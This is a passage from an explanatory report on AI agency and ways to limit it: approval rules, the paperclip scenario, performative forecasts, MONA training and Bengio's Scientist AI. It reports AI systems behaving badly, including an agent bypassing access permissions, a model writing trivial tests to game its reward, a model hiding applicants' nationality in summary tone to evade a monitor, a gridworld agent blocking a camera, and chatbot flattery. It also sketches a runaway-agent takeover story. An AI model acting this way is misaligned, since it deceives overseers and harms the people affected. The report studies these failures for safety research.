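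Fortune reported that a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. A reader could have ignored the same text in a chat window, but submitting it made the mistake a problem for people who had never agreed to use Claude. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the mistake "unacceptable".

Somebody has to notice a bad action and undo it, if possible. By then, the agent may have taken further steps that depend on the mistake, such as booking a hotel to match a flight on the wrong date.

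Requiring the user's approval prevents some of this but takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approving a purchase takes one minute and that one purchase in 100 is wrong. Reviewing 100 purchases takes 100 minutes and prevents one mistake, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong purchase is worse for the user than losing 100 minutes. A non-refundable flight to the wrong city probably is, but the wrong brand of rice isn't. If the user overlooks half the mistakes, the threshold doubles to 200 minutes. It therefore makes sense to require approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and to let the agent do the rest without it.

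Such a rule works only if the agent can't get around it. One team in Pan and colleagues' study tried to give its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could bypass those limits when different tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Much less can go wrong when a workflow can only read records and draft text.

### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
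|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed company workflow (insurance) | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Builders' estimate that such systems are over ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague |
| Personal agent (Dots or Muse) | High | High | High | Medium | Over 10 million Muse accounts in a month and a half, and over 3 million people prompting it weekly |

The insurance workflow's low rating for directness assumes that a clinician reviews each request before it reaches the insurer. The rating would be medium if simple cases went through without review. The low rating for goal-directedness assumes that the workflow tries to describe each case correctly. If its builders rewarded it for winning approvals, it might learn to describe patients as sicker than they are, and this rating would rise.

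The personal agent rates high on directness because it can act through its user's real accounts, assuming it needs approval for purchases but not for every email or booking. It rates only medium on planning, even though an assignment can last for months. An agent that checks for cheaper internet deals every morning makes nearly the same decision each day, and few of those decisions depend on earlier ones.

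## When a question-answering system becomes part of an agent

A system that only answers questions has little agency by itself, but it can become part of something with much more agency when people or programs act on its answers. A program can carry out its answers in a loop, people can follow a plan it wrote that includes harmful steps, or its forecast can bring about the event it predicts.

### The paperclip story

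*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical language model that seems too limited to be dangerous. The model has no goals, no memory and no information about where it is running, and at each step it can do only about as much thinking as a human does in ten seconds.

The owner of a question-answering model needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks it how to get them. The model recommends two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model answers with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. The owner reads the program, decides not to run it, and follows the original advice.

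The post then imagines what could have happened if the owner had run the program. It might have crashed, or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one of the many calls to the model might have produced code to coordinate the others. Without any change to the model itself, later calls might have improved that code and spread it to other computers, until one branch shut down its rivals and pursued paperclips with growing skill, killing everyone in the process.

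The "tiger" of the title is optimisation, the search for whatever best achieves a goal. Agents are its "teeth" because they are such an effective means. The argument has six steps:

1. Developers train a model to give very good answers, without giving it goals of its own.
2. For many goals, one of the most effective methods is to set up an agent.
3. A good enough model will therefore sometimes recommend setting one up, simply because it would work. (*Doubtful*)
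4. Somebody follows the recommendation.
5. The agent keeps working, and improves itself, before anybody stops it. (*Very doubtful*)
6. An agent that pursues a single goal hard enough does enormous harm. (*Doubtful for narrow goals*)

Step 3 depends on what developers reward. Most people who ask for paperclips want the name of a shop. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* suggested that developers might train models not to write programs that call themselves. But many customers want such programs, so this training would make the models less useful to them.

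Step 4 is the best supported in the list, even though the owner in the story refuses. Another commenter pointed out that programmers were already sharing a tool that let GPT-3 run commands on their computers, and companies now sell coding agents that do this routinely.

Step 5 is the weakest. The program in the story calls the model by an invented name, so it probably wouldn't have run. It also misspells a variable, presumably by accident, so each request for code would have left out the idea it was about. A commenter objected more generally that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan, not only beforehand. The post's author replied that the model in the story does produce each action as the need arises. That is true, but a model that can respond well to events throughout a long project is much more capable than the one the story began with.

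On step 6, one commenter gave the example of measuring a piece of wood with extreme precision, where the answer is only a number on paper. The author agreed that this is safe because the question allows only a narrow range of answers, so the argument is about broad goals.

The first four steps support the more modest conclusion that a model without goals can supply the intelligence for an agent. The author describes being an agent as "primarily a way to actualize power, rather than a source of it". A dog, for example, is an agent, but it can do only limited damage because its intelligence is limited.

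### Route one: a loop around the model

In the story the model writes the loop, but people usually write it. A simple version looks like this:

```
notes = "Goal: get 5,000 paperclips by tomorrow."
repeat at most 50 times:
    step = model(notes + "What is the next step?")
    if step is "finished": stop
    result = run(step)
    notes = notes + step + result
```

At each step, the model only answers the question of what to do next. The other lines supply most of the agency. The first line sets a goal, and the last keeps a record so that each step can depend on earlier ones. The word `run` makes the system's impact direct. Replacing it with `show` would make the system an adviser, which is Karnofsky's separation of computing from acting.

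A person can also take the place of `run`. Someone who copies each command from a chatbot into a computer without reading it, then pastes back the result, has built the same agent, though it runs more slowly.

### Route two: a harmful plan that people carry out

Suppose a hospital asks a planning system how to get the shortest average wait in its emergency department. The system predicts 70 minutes if the hospital hires four nurses, 55 if it reorganises shifts, and 15 if receptionists register patients only when a doctor is free. If the system scores plans only on the recorded wait, which starts at registration, the third plan scores best. Patients would wait as long as before, and nobody would be keeping track of who was sickest. This could happen even though the system has no goal of hurting anyone and people carry out every step.

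*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), makes a general argument of this kind. It argues that the danger comes from plans that push the world into a state that is very hard to reach, rather than from anything mysterious about agents. Its example is a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly difficult goal. Such plans are sure to have only their success in common, so many would presumably do great damage along the way.

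But real systems don't pick plans at random. In the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a reader made a similar objection about neural networks, saying that training favours simple solutions over the many others that would work as well. A language model's plans also tend to resemble the plans people write, which mostly leave bystanders alone. But the argument about random plans gets stronger as the goal gets harder and as developers select plans more heavily for success.

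An earlier post, *Tools want to become agents* (2014), adds that the planning system is one of its owner's most useful resources, so for almost any goal, the best plan might be to turn the system into an agent with that goal. The plan could have much the same effect without stating this openly, by leading people to consult the system often and always follow its advice.

One commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" wouldn't create an agent that carried on. Others answered that a system can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still be to build an agent. In another example from the discussion, a machine has two modules, each for a different type of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay. The owner may need that module later, but the request covered only the current problem.

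People can prevent this kind of harm by reading the plan, if they can recognise the harmful step. A hospital manager would probably notice the trick with registration, but it would be easier to miss at step 140 of a 300-step reorganisation.

### Route three: a forecast that makes itself true

A forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon, but a forecast about people can change what they do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the real probability becomes

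$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The term after the minus sign is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those three forecasts are right. Announcing a 10% chance of a run reassures customers and makes a run 10% likely, while announcing 90% frightens them and makes it 90% likely. Other forecasts are wrong; announcing 30%, for example, makes a run 24.6% likely.

If the newspaper published the low forecast for 100 such banks, about ten would suffer runs, compared with about 90 if it published the high one. Its record would be perfectly accurate either way, so something other than accuracy must determine which forecast it publishes, and therefore whether about 80 of the banks suffer runs.

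Developers might train the AI with a scoring rule, which rewards forecasts according to what happens. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster gets twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities it announced. When forecasts can't affect events, honesty earns the best average score. For this bank, the rule gives the following results:

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance of a run | Average score |
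|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% score the same, so the score gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank safer. An AI that chose its announcement to maximise its score would instead announce that a run was certain, because the rule rewards confident forecasts that usually come true. This would almost certainly ruin the bank, even though the AI had no goal concerning banks.

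Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that avoid this. The AI treats readers' reaction to its last forecast as fixed and moves its next forecast towards the real chance given that reaction, so it never gains by influencing them. If it starts at 50%, readers' reaction makes the real chance 47.6%, so it announces that next, and its forecasts gradually fall to 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to 90%. The starting point decides the outcome even though the AI isn't steering, and the developer may have chosen that starting point without thinking about banks.

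Another option is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes the influence, but it doesn't tell customers the risk they face once the newspaper has published. For Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes leaving the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to ordinary code that follows written criteria.

The bank's formula is invented, and most forecasts have much less influence on the outcome. If raising the announced chance by ten points always moves the real chance by clearly less than ten, only one forecast is accurate, so the AI can't choose among several. Even then, an AI that maximises its score may move its forecast away from the accurate one. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

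### Can people keep the parts separate?

Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that oracles were worth developing even though agents would be more competitive. He added a note in 2022 that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but its arguments are still worth considering.

Byrnes pointed out that people can ask an oracle how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent, and make the changes themselves. They will also have to agree to stop somewhere, because a more powerful and less safe design will always be possible. Byrnes thought oracles were a good place to stop, partly because turning one into an unrestrained agent should be harder than removing the restraints from an existing agent. Stopping there would also allow a simple rule that outside auditors could check: very capable AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen.

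The loop above takes only six lines, which is a serious problem for the claim about difficulty. Byrnes conceded that the barrier was probably not very high and might depend on who could access the oracle. A company can watch for loops if outsiders can use its model only through a website, but not if it publishes the model.

The pixel rule is better, because an auditor can check a machine's connections more easily than its intentions. But it deals only with the first route, and only if no other program reads the screen. It would still allow the hospital's plan and the newspaper's forecast, since both would fit on a screen. Byrnes assumed that researchers would first make oracles honest and non-manipulative, but an honest answer can still contain a harmful plan or cause what it predicts. Commenters also raised Branwen's objection about speed, and said that a company or government could argue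 that each upgraded system was still too narrow for the rule to apply.

A different approach is to build agents from separate parts, so that no single system has everything an agent needs: goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. People already divide these between them. A client may describe a problem to a coach, who suggests a plan and leaves the client to act. An employee may build a website to a brief without knowing why the company wants it. Similarly, an AI planner could work towards whatever goal its user wrote down without having a goal of its own. Planning doesn't seem to require sharing the goal, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it.

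Separate parts are easier to inspect and replace. But developers may find it hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it goals. Separating the parts may also make the system less efficient, because a good planner often needs to decide what to find out next, which ties planning to understanding. Even if each part is safe, somebody still has to check what they do together.

When people write the code that joins an agent's parts, they can at least read it. They can also cap the number of steps, log every command and stop the program. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on this by putting any agency in code that people can audit, but its scope does not cover the safety of agents built on its predictor.

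The six-line loop is easy to understand, but reading it doesn't show which commands the model will generate. The 50-step limit can also fail, because a command run at step 12 could start a second program with no limit. So besides reading the loop, people need to restrict what `run` can do, for example by confining it to an isolated computer.

### When the whole has more agency than its parts

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers pay too much attention to individual models. It defines agency by three abilities: to act towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat has only the first. A system can have all three to a high degree even if none of its components does, because tools, memory and contact with other agents can supply what a component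 lacks.

In their simplest example, one agent divides up a task and gives part of it to another. Each agent can choose only how to pursue the goal it receives, but together they also generate new goals. As the chain of agents gets longer, the user's original request limits each new goal less. Suppose a magazine asks its agent for more subscribers. That agent asks a second to find out what rival magazines' readers want, and the second asks a third to get a list of those readers. The third might take the list from a badly protected database. Each request is a plausible interpretation of the one before, but the magazine would have refused the last one.

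Miehling and colleagues draw on fields such as psychology and biology rather than on experiments, and stress that such effects aren't automatic. Their paper gives good reason to test whole systems, but it doesn't show how often a group of weak agents becomes a strong one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations might be group agents of this sort, and that they could arise from markets in AI services without anyone designing them.

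Corporations are a precedent for treating a group as an agent. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the idea that a corporation is a legal agent in its own right is less contentious than the idea that a group can bear moral responsibility. Safety researchers can rate a group's goal-directedness as they would a single system's, without settling the moral question, if assuming that the group has a goal makes its behaviour easier to predict.

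### What to rate

A rating of the model alone would not reflect the difference between `run` and `show`. A developer that publishes a model should still test how well it works in a loop, because customers will use it in one, but that test measures capability.

Rating the product together with everyone who uses it would give any reference work a high rating, regardless of its software. Wikipedia's readers, for example, include surgeons and generals, and the rating would count everything they do.

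The best default is to rate the whole product, including its model, scaffold, tools and permissions. The rating should also include the product's users when they have stopped making real decisions. A clerk who approves 200 of a system's letters in an eight-hour day has more than two minutes for each, while one who approves 200 in an hour has 18 seconds and does little more than delay them. The product's directness is higher in the second case, even though the software is identical.

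When a forecast about the bank is public, each customer still makes a real decision, so directness is low for any one of them, but their combined reaction is predictable enough to make the forecast come true. A company that connects several low-agency products, so that each acts on another's output, should rate the combination as a new system.

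## Reducing agency inside a trained model

Approval steps, restricted tools and fixed workflows limit an agent without changing its model. Developers could also reduce agency inside the model, either by training it differently or by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. Google DeepMind researchers have tested a training method that removes most of the reward for planning ahead. There is much less evidence for adjusting internal activity.

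### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. If a move at step 3 leads to a high reward at step 40, training makes that move more likely. Models can learn useful plans this way, but they can also learn to cheat in stages, for example by tampering with how their work is scored and then collecting the higher score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking.

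In a situation $s_i$, ordinary training favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The sum covers all the rewards still to come, averaged over the possible outcomes.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

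$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model, but must judge the action without seeing its results. The overseer is needed only during training, so the finished system doesn't have to wait for approval.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and its developers can score the program only with the model's own tests. With invented numbers, the rewards might be:

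| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training compares the total rewards, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Because MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, the model learns to write thorough ones, and at the second step it learns to write programs that pass them. This works if the overseer rates the trivial tests even slightly lower, without having to recognise them as the start of a trick. If the overseer gave both sets 0.8, MONA would favour neither, and the outcome would depend on which kind the model already tended to write.

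MONA also weakens the usual reason for an AI system to seek power, because training doesn't reward the model for gaining money or access that would only help later, unless the overseer approves. But the model can still get more reward by misleading the overseer about the current step. It may also make long-term plans that training never rewarded, because it has learned from text written by people who plan.

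### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each of the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In one setting, which resembled the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After ordinary training, the Gemini model wrote tests that were correct but far too easy. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, describes a typical case in which the only test is that an empty list gives zero, and the program always returns zero.

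The model with ordinary training scored higher on its own tests, but the MONA-trained model wrote better programs, as measured by good tests that neither model had seen. The paper plots these scores over ten training runs per method without stating final values. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at such problems to improve much, so normal training may not produce a gain of the same size.

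Lindner thinks MONA worked here partly because the rating model gave slightly higher ratings to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't try a rater whose ratings were unaffected by thoroughness. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the first step of a cheat is rated as highly as honest work.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that hinted at it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

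With ordinary training, the model scored close to the maximum of 1, while its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary described her finances favourably when she was listed as Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when she was listed as English. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. It lost more than half of the measured reward, but only the part the developers had wanted to rule out.

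The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a simple game on a grid of 16 squares. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected this. The agent was meant to push in one box, but it could earn two points by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the original team's published data, shown in the first two rows below, and adds a new experiment.

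| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (Heath) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal overseer's judgements came from a program that already played the game perfectly and honestly. No developer of a new system would have such a program. Heath replaced it with two simple models trained to predict whether a move would lead to honest play or to cheating. The agent then stopped cheating, but it also usually failed at the task.

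That result is weak evidence about learned overseers in general. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and did most of the runs only once. The agent also failed at nearly everything, so it had few chances to cheat. No one has yet independently replicated the main result in full, since Heath reran only the simplest version of the original experiment.

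### How far ahead, and who judges

Developers can also train an agent on rewards from the next few steps and use the overseer's judgement for the rest of the task. In Camera Dropbox, when Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent did the task less reliably if it looked only one step ahead. It performed well again without cheating when it looked a few steps further, but it cheated when it looked too far ahead. The safe range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside a game, nobody knows in advance how many steps a cheat will take, so developers would have to guess cautiously.

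The size of a step matters too. Lindner suggests that developers might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day, and should choose the longest step in which the system couldn't do serious harm. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs.

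The overseer also needs to avoid rewarding actions for their real results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary the score that a frozen copy of the model received for a decision based on it. The model in training again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. MONA had removed the model's reward for cooperating with its own later steps, but the new scoring method rewarded it for cooperating with the copy.

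### Can a model outperform its overseer?

The main objection to MONA is that it rewards a plan only if the overseer can see its merit. A model that has learned things its overseer doesn't know may produce an excellent plan that looks pointless to the overseer, and training will then steer the model away from that plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They say MONA would make such a move difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn.

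They reply that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it. Lindner often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea despite being unable to come up with it alone. Lindner expects that this kind of feedback could train an AI to be a much better researcher than its overseer.

A proof in the paper supports part of this. Suppose an expert's usual approach to a problem would score 5 points. The expert is then shown a different first step and correctly estimates that they could score 7 by continuing from it. A model that imitates the expert scores 5, while one trained perfectly with MONA on the expert's estimates scores at least 7. The MONA model therefore does at least as well as the expert. But the proof assumes that the estimates are accurate, and an expert may badly misjudge an unfamiliar plan.

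Go may be a more hopeful example than the paper suggests. Filan points out that Lee and the commentators took Move 37 seriously once they saw it. People had to look about ten moves ahead to understand some of the opening moves that Go programs have since discovered, but that is a small part of a typical game, which lasts around 200 moves. Filan proposes training a Go program with the judgements of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. This would be a good test because playing strength in Go is easy to measure.

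A commenter on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, asked whether developers would be better off letting the overseer choose the actions itself if it is good enough to judge each one. A co-author of the paper replied that real performance had risen during MONA training in both language-model experiments, so the models were finding useful actions they wouldn't have chosen at the start. The co-author conceded that some of the improvement came from other feedback, such as whether a program ran.

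Developers can also use a more capable overseer, such as a team of experts or a prediction market, in which people bet on whether a plan will succeed. This raises the cap but can bring back the original problem. In the loan example, traders might notice that a summary with a hidden clue would lead to a high score and bet on it, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. Filan notes that the worst overseer can predict the high score but can't see that it comes from cheating. An overseer who can't predict the score has no reason to reward the cheat, and one who can predict the score and also see the cheating will reject it.

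The cap reduces performance most where a system can find plans that experts don't understand, but developers don't need MONA in some of those fields because success can be scored reliably. Winning is the goal in Go, and a proof checker can confirm a theorem however strange the argument is. The loss is harder to avoid in a field such as business strategy, where the available scores are unreliable and the best plan may be one that no expert would recognise.

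In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. That reason seems weaker now that coding agents have copied hundreds of official solutions from GitHub, although researchers did catch them. But the case for MONA still rests on small experiments. Lindner said the team had hoped to demonstrate it on realistic tasks but hadn't managed to.

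### Adjusting a model's internal activity

Boddy and Joseph propose changing the model as it runs rather than changing its training. They divide agency into three traits. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, *independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking, and *goal persistence* is how hard it keeps trying when its first approaches fail.

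At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat the list as a point in space and look for a direction in which the point moves when a trait gets stronger. Boddy and Joseph propose to control each trait with a slider:

1. Train a simple formula, called a probe, on examples of the trait in multi-step tasks, so that it can read the trait's strength from the model's internal numbers.
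2. Train a second probe to supply a direction $v$ that changes the model's behaviour when added to those numbers.
3. While the model runs, replace its internal numbers $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, and adjust $\alpha$ until the first probe's reading matches the slider.

If an operator set persistence to −0.5 and the probe read 0.3, the controller would lower $\alpha$ until the reading fell to −0.5. An AI research assistant might be set to high independence but low rigidity. Regulators could limit the settings for each industry, and insurers could charge more for higher ones. The paper reports no tests of these ideas. Its main precedent is a dashboard that let users adjust a chatbot's assumptions about their age, gender, education and income, which is quite different from changing how an agent pursues a goal.

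The closest test is *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), which looked for internal directions for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference, in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran the model 1,800 times on simulated tasks. Steering along the autonomy direction at moderate strength cut the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool uses from 0.30 to 2.10. Internal adjustments can therefore change how independently a model acts.

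However, all five directions mainly affected whether the model acted or asked, so the traits were not separate. Even the deference direction, which should have made the model ask more, made it act more independently. The persistence direction had no reliable effect. These results are a serious problem for a design with a separate slider for each trait.

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee good control, either. Yap's probes for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use direction made the model act more, while the risk-taking direction just suppressed its activity. Boddy and Joseph propose choosing where to intervene by measuring the effect on behaviour, which might avoid such failures. Yap also found that steering worked only if it began while the model was reading its instructions. If other models behave the same way, adjusting $\alpha$ halfway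 through an answer would be too late.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two smaller models. Nine of the traits concerned agents, such as being autonomous and goal-oriented, and both models showed all nine strongly without steering. Steering towards these traits raised their scores by only 2 to 4 points out of 100 on average, partly because the scores had little room to rise.

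Both studies increased the traits, whereas a safety control would need to reduce them. Neither study measured how well the steered models completed their tasks. Yap counted tool uses and found that the model stopped using tools at high steering strengths, while Zeng, Emami and Choi had a model score single answers for each trait. It is therefore still unknown how much usefulness a model would lose if developers reduced its agency this way.

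### Ratings

MONA lowers goal-directedness and long-term planning, at least as far as these come from reinforcement learning. It doesn't change underspecification, because the model still works out how to do each step. It also doesn't change directness of impact, which depends on the tools the deployer provides. Boddy and Joseph's sliders for rigidity and persistence would mainly lower goal-directedness, and their slider for independence would lower underspecification by making the model ask for more guidance. The sliders would affect directness of impact only if the model also asked before acting.

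| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming model with ordinary training | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Higher scores on its own tests, but worse programs |
| Programming model trained with MONA | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Better programs than ordinary training, judged by tests it hadn't seen |

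The MONA-trained model rates medium on goal-directedness because training still rewards it for immediate results and the overseer's approval, whereas Scientist AI would get no reward for consequences. The MONA-trained model's low rating for planning applies to a task with only two steps. On a long project, a MONA-trained agent would probably rate medium, because the overseer would reward steps that fit a plan the overseer understood.

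## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

MONA stops rewarding a model for the later results of its actions, but still rewards it for pleasing an overseer. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would remove both rewards. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The predictor's training would depend only on how well its probabilities fit the evidence, not on what happens when people act on them.

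*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as a safer alternative to general-purpose agents. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build it. LawZero divides agency into affordances (a system's means of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. It wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. In July 2026, Bengio and fifteen co-authors set out the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

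### One question from start to finish

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks whether Somarel, a fictional sleeping pill, makes people over 75 more likely to fall. The system's answer depends on how it rewrites its sources, how it predicts and what it will release.

*Rewriting the sources.* Before training, a program turns every text into statements that are definitely true or false, a process the researchers call contextualization. Somarel's maker claims in a leaflet that the drug doesn't cause falls. The program records that the maker made this claim in March 2025, which is true even if the drug does cause falls. It treats a nurse's complaint on a forum in the same way. A greeting, which is neither true nor false, becomes a record that somebody said hello. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as plain facts, such as the fact that 31 of the 200 patients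 who took Somarel in a trial had a fall.

The statement "Somarel makes people over 75 more likely to fall" is a hypothesis that could explain the records, not a fact in the data. If it is true, it explains both the trial result and the nurse's complaint, while the maker's commercial interests could explain the leaflet. The predictor has to estimate whether what people wrote about the drug is true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what people tend to write about it.

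*Predicting.* The correct answer, for this design, is the Bayesian posterior. To find it, one starts with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and then shifts weight towards those that fit the data. In symbols, the predictor's answer $Q(y\mid x)$ should approach

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is any condition the user adds, $P_0$ is the starting set of beliefs and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records. Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

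The predictor can answer immediately, perhaps giving a 75% chance that the pill causes falls. It can also work through possible explanations from a second model, the Explainer. Suppose one explanation is that the pill is still in older people's blood the next morning. The predictor gives this explanation a 60% chance of being right. It puts the chance that the pill causes falls at 90% if the explanation is right and 30% if it is wrong. The weighted average is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.66, or 66%. The two answers should agree, so training penalises differences between them. The pharmacist can also check the explanation.

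*Releasing.* The scaffold decides whether the pharmacist sees the 66%. The designers have chosen a harmful event *H*, in this case that Somarel seriously injures someone. The scaffold also gets the predictor's estimates of the probability of *H* if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It converts both estimates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a set threshold.

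Suppose the predictor estimates a 4% chance of *H* if the scaffold withholds the answer and 2% if the scaffold releases it, because doctors would prescribe the pill more carefully. The scaffold releases the answer. Another user then asks how much Somarel could be in a drink without a person tasting it. The predictor estimates that an answer would raise the chance of *H* from 4% to 10%, an increase of 0.98 in log-odds. If the threshold is 0.5, the scaffold withholds this answer.

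### Training that ignores consequences

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames this training for flattery, because text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. Suppose raters compare two answers about Somarel. One gives a 66% chance that it causes falls, and the other tells the user not to worry. If the raters prefer the second, training makes the chatbot more likely to reassure users, regardless of what the trial found.

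Scientist AI's training has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. For example, if two predictors fit the data equally well, training must not favour the one whose answers lead to results that somebody prefers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of releasing its answers, and the scaffold's harm check relies on this ability.

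This also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the most accurate one. That practice can favour a version that makes its users more predictable, as with the click predictor described earlier. Under the 2026 design, developers would have to choose between versions using only the original data. They could add later observations to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records.

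*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also defines the idea mathematically as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely according to the starting beliefs, swapping them shouldn't change how training affects a predictor. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance of a move up, and if it announces any chance between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance.

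A predictor with a hidden goal of steering the number towards 10 could announce a 75% chance of moving up whenever the number was below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. But up and down are symmetric in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives a 75% chance of moving up from 5 must also give a 75% chance of moving down from −5. It therefore can't always push the number towards 10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because that strategy is symmetric.

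The paper requires this symmetry of the training process but not of every predictor produced during training, because a partly trained network will make asymmetric mistakes. The researchers concede that the symmetry would be hard to confirm from a system's behaviour, and they haven't worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule against rewarding consequences.

### The safety bound

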